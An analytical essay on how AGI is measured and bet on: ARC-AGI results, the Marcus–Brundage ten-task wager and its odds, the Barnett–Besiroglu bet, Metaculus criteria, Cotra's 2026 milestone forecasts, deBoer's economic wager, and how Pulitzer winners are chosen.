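Some people argue that failing ARC-AGI shows that a system isn't AGI, but that passing it shows very little. The first claim is reasonable if the system had a fair chance. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which appeared to show that it lacked something almost everyone has. OpenAI then reported that changing two settings raised the score to 38.3%. Much of the failure had therefore come from the loss of memory between moves. The higher score was still far below the human baseline, so the model still wasn't AGI, but the 7.8% had made it look much further from AGI than it was.

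Systems that ARC Prize does not consider AGI have now beaten all three versions of ARC-AGI, so a system can evidently pass without being AGI. If an AGI would certainly pass and a lesser system would pass 80% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a system is AGI from 10% to only about 12%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's success was evidence of intelligence or a sign that ARC was poorly suited to measuring it, and outlined a broader benchmark.

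Solving one version of a benchmark is stronger evidence about narrower questions. ARC Prize says that before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The benchmark directly tested Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, so anyone who doubted AGI mainly because machines need far more trial and error than people should give the result real weight.

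Actions are only one measure of efficiency, though. The count leaves out thinking between moves and anything a model learned in training. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* likewise cautions that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not, by itself, AGI or the ability to do research independently.

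ARC Prize replaces each test that AI beats, which can be criticized as moving the goalposts, but *ARC-AGI-3* said at launch that the test measures a gap that changes as AI improves. The effort needed to find that gap is also evidence. For the third version, ARC Prize set up its own game studio and had 486 people try 414 candidate games. For the next version, it is considering ideas such as self-improving AI and open-ended innovation, which would be very different from puzzles that an untrained visitor can solve in twenty minutes.

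AI models still fail some tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such prompts in November, choosing ones that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

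## The ten-task bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

Developers can often raise a score on one kind of puzzle by training on similar puzzles, so some people prefer to bet on a list of very different tasks. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a list of ten on December 30, 2024. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expected very fast progress. He wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027.

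### The challenge to Elon Musk

Four of the ten tasks come from an earlier bet that never took place. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake within hours, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the Kapor–Kurzweil wager. Musk had not answered when the article appeared.

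Marcus and Ernest Davis had drawn up five tasks: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a large program without bugs, and translate published proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would have needed three of the five to win, and none called for prize-winning work.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, after the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Taylor later marked Musk's guess "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts.

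### The tasks and the rules

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage chose four tasks they would expect ordinary adults to be able to do, two that need an expert, and four at the limit of what the most capable people can do.

| Level | Task | In the 2022 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | yes, in a simpler form |
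| Ordinary adult | 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | yes |
| Ordinary adult | 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* length and quality, without obvious hallucinations | no |
| Ordinary adult | 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | no |
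| Expert | 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | no |
| Expert | 6. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert | yes |
| Limit of human ability | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | no |
| Limit of human ability | 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | no |
| Limit of human ability | 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | no |
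| Limit of human ability | 10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | yes |

For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must work with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone and can take months. They must decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Brundage can therefore get credit for a task AI could have done, even if nobody had a commercial reason to do it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, nor would a system built entirely for a single task. Some tailoring is allowed, since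 human screenwriters have also watched films before they write a screenplay.

The feasibility rule is fair to Brundage, but it makes the judges' job difficult. Testing all ten tasks at the full allowance would cost $10 million in computing and take 100 person-weeks of work, for a bet with $22,000 at stake. The judges will probably have to rely on what other people have published. If nobody has spent the full allowance on an AI-written book, they will have to guess how good the book would have been.

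The terms also rarely say how often a system has to succeed, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Marcus and Brundage's announcement. The word "reliably" appears in the tasks about novels and coding but not in the one about legal briefs. A system that invents cases in nine briefs and gets the tenth right might pass or fail, depending on the judges.

### The amended proof task

The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the proof task, and the bettors softened the task after he discussed it with Davis. A published proof usually relies on earlier theorems, which rely on others. A computer can check the proof only if someone has also translated all of that earlier work into formal language, and libraries of formal mathematics cover only part of the subject. A ten-page paper could therefore require translating many hundreds of pages of other work.

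Under the amendment, the test uses only proofs that rest on theorems and definitions already in those libraries, or that a reader can trace back to them through a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left the page limit to be announced. An AI passes if it converts 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The amendment makes each paper easier, but a perfect score is still hard to achieve. A system with a 95% chance on each paper would convert all 20 only about 36% of the time. It would need about a 99.5% chance on each to have a 90% chance of passing. The terms don't cover a paper whose own proof contains a mistake.

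### What Brundage needs to win

The two lower levels contain only six tasks, so Brundage needs AI to complete at least two of the four hardest. One can be the proof task, but at least one must be the Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel task. If AI completes only one of those three, it must also complete all seven other tasks on the list.

The table shows his chance of winning if success on each task is independent of success on the others.

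| Chance of each of the other seven tasks | Each prize task has a 10% chance | Each has a 30% chance | Each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| 95% | 20% | 52% | 74% |
| 80% | 7% | 22% | 40% |

Real tasks aren't independent. An AI that could write a great novel could probably write a great screenplay too. The three prize items therefore give Brundage fewer separate chances than the table implies. If an AI would either succeed at all three or fail at all three, he would have only the 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a single prize item, even if the other seven tasks were certain to be solved.

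### What the odds reveal

Brundage promised $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus promised $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. If p is the probability that Brundage wins, he breaks even when

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. To reach that figure in the independent case, he would need a 55% chance on each prize task even if the other seven were certain.

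At the generous odds Marcus accepted, the bet favours him if he puts Brundage's chance of winning anywhere below 91%. He could have accepted it whether he thought that chance was 80% or 1%, so the odds don't show that he gave himself only a 9% chance. Marcus and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's strong confidence.

The stakes are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem, because both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the winner decides where all of it goes. Neither man profits from being right, and either would lose very little by being wrong if he thought well of the other's charity. Brundage does risk his reputation as a forecaster, but he may have offered 10 to 1 because he wanted to test his stated views in public, without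 being 91% sure of winning.

### The ten tasks in late 2026

Nobody appears to have run a public trial of any of the ten tasks under the bet's terms, so their status has to be inferred from related work.

The task about novels may be the closest to being solved. Taylor judged at the end of 2025 that AI could "perhaps" pass it. The film task is harder to assess, because a system has to follow pictures, sound and timing for two hours and know which moments are funny. One reader asked what a machine should say about films whose viewers still disagree over what happened. Marcus, who isn't a judge, replied that he would accept an answer such as "hard to say", with considerations on each side.

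GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence on video games, since it had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games for itself, but those games are tiny compared with commercial ones. *Hurtling through 2026* gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special fine-tuning. Playing Pokémon that well would still not meet the bet's wording, because the bet asks for a new game and players have been publishing guides to Pokémon for decades.

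The obituary and legal-brief tasks both depend on an AI not making things up. Invented cases are easy to catch by checking a legal database, so testing the brief task on a hundred briefs would take little work. An obituary also has to be engaging, which an editor would have to judge. Marcus complained at the end of 2025 that GPT-5 had not solved hallucinations, but that is too old to show whether the models of late 2026 can do either task.

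AI agents can now write far more than 10,000 lines of code, but they still struggle to do it "reliably" and to make the code "bug-free". *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes projects that would take people weeks or months, in which agents built a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, though "not perfectly". It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, but solved only four reliably.

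The same gap appears in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). Its author expected that by the end of 2026, AIs would have an even chance of completing jobs that take a person years, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the author expected them to complete only jobs that take a person hours or days. The bet's coding task is harder in that a non-expert's description is much vaguer than the specification for a compiler. It may also be easier in some ways because, as a reader pointed out, 10,000 lines could mean anything from a simple website to part of an operating system.

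AI has made the most progress on the proof task. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*, by The Random Archivist, reports that about 42% of the principal results in OpenAI's October 2026 release of new mathematics have formal proofs that a computer can check. This makes it quite plausible that an AI could formalise a typical paper. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the model was formalising its own work, whereas the bet requires an AI to formalise 20 papers by other people without a failure. Trying this now would not be expensive.

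Nobody has yet shown that AI can write prize-calibre books or screenplays under anything like these conditions. The discovery task has a more serious candidate. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It is unclear whether the cost fits the bet's allowance. TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of 'vibe mathing'* relays an estimate of about $1 million, while Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* puts it in the millions. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is correct but say it has taught them little, so it is hard to defend calling the result "paradigm-shifting" so far.

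Cost matters less for the October results. In *AI #189*, Zvi says they include 90 of the top 500 open problems, which took an average of three hours of high-end computing each.

### Forecasts before the deadline

The day after announcing the bet, Marcus predicted with "high confidence" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor graded the prediction correct. So did Marcus in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, where he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and said that perhaps none of the tasks had been solved.

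The prediction was right, but it should barely change anyone's estimate of who will win. Brundage's bet runs to the end of 2027, and someone who expected progress to accelerate could easily have expected four or fewer successes after one year. The prediction was also about a single system, while the bet allows several.

In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. By November, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* had Marcus at 85.5% and Brundage at 14.5%. Both forecasts put Brundage far below the 91% chance of winning at which his stake breaks even. They also predate AI's 2026 results in mathematics, which surprised nearly everyone. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed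 in December 2024, the month of the bet, and their median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd also recalls that Marcus dismissed an optimistic 2025 forecast about AI mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy".

That miss is a reason to trust Marcus's record a little less than 16 out of 17 suggests. It raises Brundage's chances even less, because progress in mathematics is relevant to only two of the ten tasks and he needs eight to win. Marcus is probably still the favourite.

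In his predictions for 2026, Marcus still held that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. When OpenAI released its results in October, he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) that the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", but might equally be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the method or the failure rate. The bet's judges would need the same information to decide whether a success came from a general system or one built for a single task.

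Brundage doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the bet's progress in 2026. In 2025 he expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, according to Taylor's collection.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, another essay from 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They say the term AGI originally meant flexible ability that carries over to new situations, not success on a fixed set of tasks. The bet is itself a fixed set of tasks, and Marcus agreed in it that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. The two positions are compatible, since strong evidence can fall short of proof, and tasks such as learning "almost any new video game" do test new situations. But if Brundage wins, Marcus will find it harder to argue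 that the tasks were too narrow.

### Whether the bar is above human level

Many readers objected to the bet as soon as it appeared. One wrote that completing the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items would show "substantially MORE capability" than AGI requires, because so few people could do them, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Another said the bar was above 99.99999% of humanity. Almost everyone alive would fail all three items without being thought to lack general intelligence.

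The reply is that a general system should be able to match the best people. A novelist and a physicist have much the same kind of brain, and they differ partly in talent but also in what they have spent their lives practising. An AI can train on every field at once, so if it has whatever general ability lets people become good at things, it ought to do excellent work in at least some fields. People who expect AGI soon sometimes set a similar standard. Taylor quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested testing for AGI by seeing whether a system could come up with something like relativity from the information Einstein had.

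This reply works only if AGI has to match the best people. A system could match a typical adult at most things and still lack whatever makes a few people exceptional. The same choice of standard came up with the human panel for ARC-AGI-3. Marcus and Brundage effectively combined the two standards, since they drew their list from essays about AGI and about intelligence "on par with leading humans".

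A system can make a prize-worthy discovery without being AGI. One reader noted that the developers of AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had just won a Nobel Prize. The rule against systems built for a single task is meant to exclude such cases.

The objection affects what the result will show, but it doesn't make the bet unfair to Brundage, who agreed to the terms and was forecasting superhuman AI. Eight successes would be very strong evidence of general ability. But Marcus would also win if AI did only seven tasks, and a system that did the six easier tasks and the proofs would count as AGI under many definitions. Marcus's 2022 rule was much more lenient. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, apparently meaning the list he had offered Musk. One reader asked to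 join Marcus's side of the new bet even if Brundage needed only six or seven tasks. Either threshold would have been a better test of whether AI had reached ordinary human generality, because Brundage could have won without AI producing any prize-calibre work.

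## Lists of milestones and how forecasters read them

Brundage wins his bet if AI can do eight of ten tasks. Other forecasters use very different counting rules. Two of them agreed to lose their bet if any two of seven events happened, and two Metaculus questions each require one system to do four things. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. If seven independent events each have a 23% chance, at least two will happen about half the time. If four independent events each have an 80% chance, all four will happen only 41% of the time.

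### Any two of seven

In April 2022 an online post claimed a greater than 30% chance that only three to seven years remained before AI became extremely dangerous. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026. They also offered a bet with a 2030 deadline, at 3 to 1 in their favour. Barnett later went through the events one by one and was shocked by his own choices.

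| Event | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing alone scores 25%, and 80% doesn't show great competence |
| One training run with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps |
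| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt each | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| An Olympiad gold medal, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes, unloads and stacks dishes at nearly human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Probably a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

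Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett immediately said that he would probably lose the second bet, but he took it because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Several readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it answered. Someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance would need to be 75% sure of two events by 2030 before Helm-Burger's side of the bet was worth taking. Barnett replied that all seven events fall well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. He was right that the events were more likely than AGI, but the bet could not show how much more likely. Someone who believed in short timelines could consistently have given the events a 60% chance and refused the bet.

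Within months a Google model far surpassed the old record on MATH, which was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them for the first time. Many were so simple that ordinary mathematics software could do them, and the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He cut his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. He thought he had learned mainly that the test was easy, and much less about the models. A reader replied that the result had also revealed abilities the models of the time already had, which should shorten his timelines too. Both updates seem right. A forecaster who has misjudged a task's difficulty can correct that mistake by reading the questions, before any AI system succeeds.

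Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23, both before two of the events had happened. Barnett wrote that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning on the original terms. The Olympiad gold followed in July. By one reader's later count, AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions but not the ones for a dishwashing robot and a nearly faultless car. If that count is right, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost by a wide margin, even though they were right about the physical tasks.

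Barnett's broader view had already changed by December 2022, when he published *Updating my AI timelines*. His median date for transformative AI had moved from around 2070 to 2047, and he thought the single most likely date was about 2035. He dated transformative AI to the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% from its previous peak, or an equally significant event occurs. Few of his reasons for the change came from the list. ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were not the barrier he had imagined, though he attributed this change to his own earlier ignorance of what such models could do. A forecasting model he had built gave 2037. He now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by three to ten years, down from 20. He had also noticed almost everyone else moving towards shorter timelines.

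After Barnett conceded, a reader told him to update his forecast again, because he had lost a bet about short timelines nearly three years early. Barnett answered that it depended on the meaning of AGI. His median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that gets very high scores on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically changes the human condition. He kept the second date at 2047 because laws, wars and other setbacks could hold back the effects of very capable software.

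### All four at once

Metaculus has two long-running questions, one on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known and the other on when somebody will announce the first general one. Each question has four requirements for the system.

| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, in a former yearly chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it |
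| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd sentences | Score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Match the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, from pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, with one attempt each |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

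A single system has to meet all four requirements, so combining a chatbot that passes the exam with a separate program that explores the Atari game doesn't count.

Language models have come closest on the parts that resemble exams. They reached 90% on the original Winograd sentences in 2019, though the question asks for a tougher version. If the reader's count for Barnett's bet is correct, some model has also passed 80% in every MMLU subject, which is above the 75% required by the second question. On the conversation parts, GPT-4.5 has succeeded in five-minute chats, but nobody appears to have run the two-hour version with determined judges. The limit on SAT papers is very hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. Purpose-built programs have explored *Montezuma's Revenge*, but with far more than 100 hours of play.

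A system meets all four requirements only when it meets the last one. Suppose three of them each have an 80% chance of being met by 2030 and the fourth has a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 5%, and even if they are correlated it can't exceed 10%. Making the three easier requirements certain would raise the chance only from 5% to 10%. A forecaster who watches models saturate exam after exam may therefore have little reason to change a date that depends on a robot assembling a model car.

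The last part may also be the one that nobody has tried. Companies earn nothing by having a chatbot learn a 1980s video game with limited playing time, and a strict two-hour Turing test needs an organiser, paid judges and volunteers. So a median date on Metaculus reflects expectations about AI, but also about whether somebody will run the test and whether the site's administrators will accept it. People who quote the date as "when forecasters expect AGI" usually leave this out.

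### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave each task on her list a probability and scored the tasks separately. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five fields. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do the easier task in each field by December 31, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She reviewed all ten on August 13 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

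| Field | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game, about as often as a top player | not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a somewhat coherent plot from a one-paragraph prompt | close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | not yet |
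| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as her favourites | not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference would publish | ambiguous |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. On the card game, agents with software written for it won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. The wording of this task changed slightly, from the win rate of "a top player" in Planned Obsolescence in January to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice in the August version, which is clearer and probably easier to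 match.

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which disagreed about the birthday party. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised one without anybody publishing it, while Sol judged the task still unmet. Cotra leaned towards Sol but settled on "unclear", since an agent might succeed if someone spent more on it than a child's party is worth. The wedding was easier to judge as unmet, because couples would gladly pay for the service and she was sure she would have heard about the first one.

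Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone doesn't establish this. Her probabilities (80% for five tasks and 20% for five others) imply five successes by the end of the year, so three or four by mid-August would have been about on schedule. Her table shows three if the visual novel counts, and five if the party and the mathematics paper also count. Her estimate therefore depends on the borderline cases and on how easily AI met some of the thresholds, especially in mathematics. The forecasts run until December 31, so the final count isn't known yet.

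One of Cotra's numerical forecasts became outdated sooner than any of the tasks. METR measures the length of the software jobs that a model completes about half the time, in hours of a human expert's work. In January the record was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. By early March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence, her guess had risen to over 100 hours, and she doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to check it.

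### Tasks that are easy to specify

In January Cotra had also given probabilities for much larger events in 2026. She put 10% on AI taking over nearly all AI research and development, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She put 5% on a system that outperforms the best human expert in every field, 2.5% on AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves without people, and 0.5% on a permanent loss of human control.

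In August she declined to raise these figures "mechanically" just because the smaller milestones had come early. One reason was that several people she respected had told her the original figures were somewhat too high. The other was that she had picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Companies can train models on them in bulk, as with ARC's grid puzzles, but not on a job where the hard part is working out what the client wants.

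Solving a task early is weak evidence that AI is about to automate research if the task would have been solved early anyway. Suppose an early success had a 60% chance in a year when full automation was coming and a 50% chance in a year when it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a forecaster's probability of full automation from 10% to just under 12%.

Her own list partly supports the explanation. Mathematics, where a program can check a proof, was far ahead of her predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track. But these fields differ in other ways too, such as how much companies spend on them, and game design was slightly ahead even though judging a visual novel takes taste. The mathematics paper is a clearer case because it involves both work that a program can check and work that a reader has to judge. By August, AI agents had found formally verified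 answers to more than a dozen open questions. Cotra called the forecast "beaten in spirit", but several readers doubted that an agent could explain its result well enough to write the paper unaided.

Software gives a similar comparison within one field. Cotra estimated in March that agents could already handle jobs of more than a hundred human hours when the specification was extremely precise, as it is for a compiler. On METR's less precisely specified tasks, the figure was about 12 hours. The compiler projects were selected because they succeeded, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it is still hard to dismiss.

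Barnett and Besiroglu specified the dishwashing robot task in great detail, down to the error rate and the minimum number of dishes, but it remained unsolved after AI had passed the exams. A precise description doesn't help much if every attempt takes minutes and may break a plate. A task seems to be easy for AI when a computer can check attempts quickly, millions of times over. People who write forecasting questions also look for outcomes that are easy to check, so their lists will tend to favour tasks that AI learns early.

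The milestones still deserve some weight. If Cotra would have lowered her 10% estimate after a slow year, she has to raise it a little after a fast one. She had already made this adjustment in the spring. After January, other forecasters had persuaded her that 10% was a bit high, and she then returned to it because of the jump in software skills.

### Bets on effects in the world

The writer Freddie deBoer wanted to avoid lists of capabilities altogether. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously when somebody can show him the consequences now. In February 2026 he offered Scott Alexander, who had won the image bet, a $5,000 wager on whether the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's reason for using economic statistics, which is that they are more or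 less objective, while terms such as AGI let people move the goalposts.

DeBoer set 17 conditions, listed in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and said he would lose if any one of them failed. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Inflation-adjusted GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Labour productivity must not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. No occupational category in the official statistics may lose half its jobs.

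Most of these limits are extremely loose. GDP could grow by 10.5% a year for three years and unemployment could reach 17% without exceeding them. One trader complained that deBoer would win even if the economy changed more than it ever has in living memory. The productivity limit is tighter, at about 6.3% a year, but that is still more than twice the 2.7% reported for 2025.

The condition on occupations is ambiguous, because the official statistics have both broad and very narrow categories and deBoer didn't say which he meant. If narrow ones count, he could lose the bet over a collapse in work for interpreters and translators, even if the rest of the economy was unaffected. The forecaster zeshen agreed with deBoer on every condition except this one. Like the Metaculus questions, deBoer's wager requires every condition to hold, so he can't be more likely to win than the least likely condition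 is to hold. In February traders gave him a 61% chance of winning on the full list. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* gives each condition its own probability, and one stood at 71% in April, so a trader who accepted that figure could not consistently have put the whole wager above it.

The wager doesn't appear to have gone ahead. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer that gives only his side, reports that Alexander rejected a three-year period and proposed ten years. DeBoer regarded this as a motte and bailey, and Marcus had accused Alexander of the same thing over the image bet.

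Alexander's published views support a more charitable reading. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Companies have to adopt the technology and train it for particular jobs, and regulators may slow them down. Someone who expected AI to reach that ability in 2028, followed by a three-year gap, would expect a fairly normal economy in February 2029 and could decline deBoer's bet without retreating from that forecast. DeBoer's complaint is stronger against anyone who predicts mass job losses within a couple of years, because that prediction is about AI's economic effects.

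However, effects don't always lag behind capabilities. In her predictions for 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue, which reached $30.5 billion instead of the $17 billion or so she expected. Revenue responds much faster than growth in the whole economy because customers can buy a useful product without reorganising their business around it.

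It also leaves out some of what people most want to know. An author replying to comments on *Broad Timelines* argues that a "measurable and uncontroversial" target need not be the best thing to forecast. In the author's example, people might reserve 1% of remote jobs for humans for legal or personal reasons, and a strict definition of full automation would then not be met because of a detail nobody cares about. National statistics have a bigger version of this problem, since an AI could be dangerous or do excellent science for years before anything unusual appeared in GDP.

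Even so, the bet on AI's effects that people did agree on has far simpler terms than deBoer's. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, requires only that US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on such growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20%, so they can think explosive growth unlikely and still have made a good bet. If they lose, they will have learned more about how fast AI spreads through an economy than about which tasks it can do.

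## Prize-level writing as a threshold

One of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage is for an AI to write a "Pulitzer-calibre" book. No official statistic can settle whether an AI has done this, as one could for a bet about economic growth, and the prize's own rules give almost no definition of the standard.

### How a book wins a Pulitzer

Columbia University awards the Pulitzer Prizes on the recommendation of a board, which appoints a jury for each category. According to a fact sheet from the Pulitzer Prizes, a jury of three to five people nominates finalists, normally three, and the board picks the winner by majority vote. The board can also vote to give no prize, or choose a book the jury did not nominate if three-quarters of its members agree. There are "no set criteria", according to the prizes' *Frequently Asked Questions* page, so the jurors and the board decide for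 themselves what makes a book "distinguished".

In 2012 the Pulitzer fiction jury considered 341 books, according to The World (2016), and nominated three. None won a majority on the board, so the board gave no fiction prize that year. The prizes' administrator told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why wasn't there a Pulitzer Prize winner for fiction this year?*, that this was "just a statement about the process". One juror told Northern Public Radio (2012) that to her all three books were winners. In 2025 the board gave the prize to Percival Everett's *James*. Literary Hub's *Did the Pulitzer Board just overrule the Jury* (2025) inferred from an extra finalist on the list that *James* had not been among the jury's three nominations.

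A book can be as good as past winners and still lose. If ten equally good novels come out in the same year, each has at most a 10% chance of the prize. A bet that an AI's book "would win" would then usually fail, even if the AI wrote as well as the winners do. "As good as the winners" is a fairer criterion because it depends only on the text, but forecasters would need to specify which winners, since matching the weakest winner of the past fifty years is much easier than matching a typical one.

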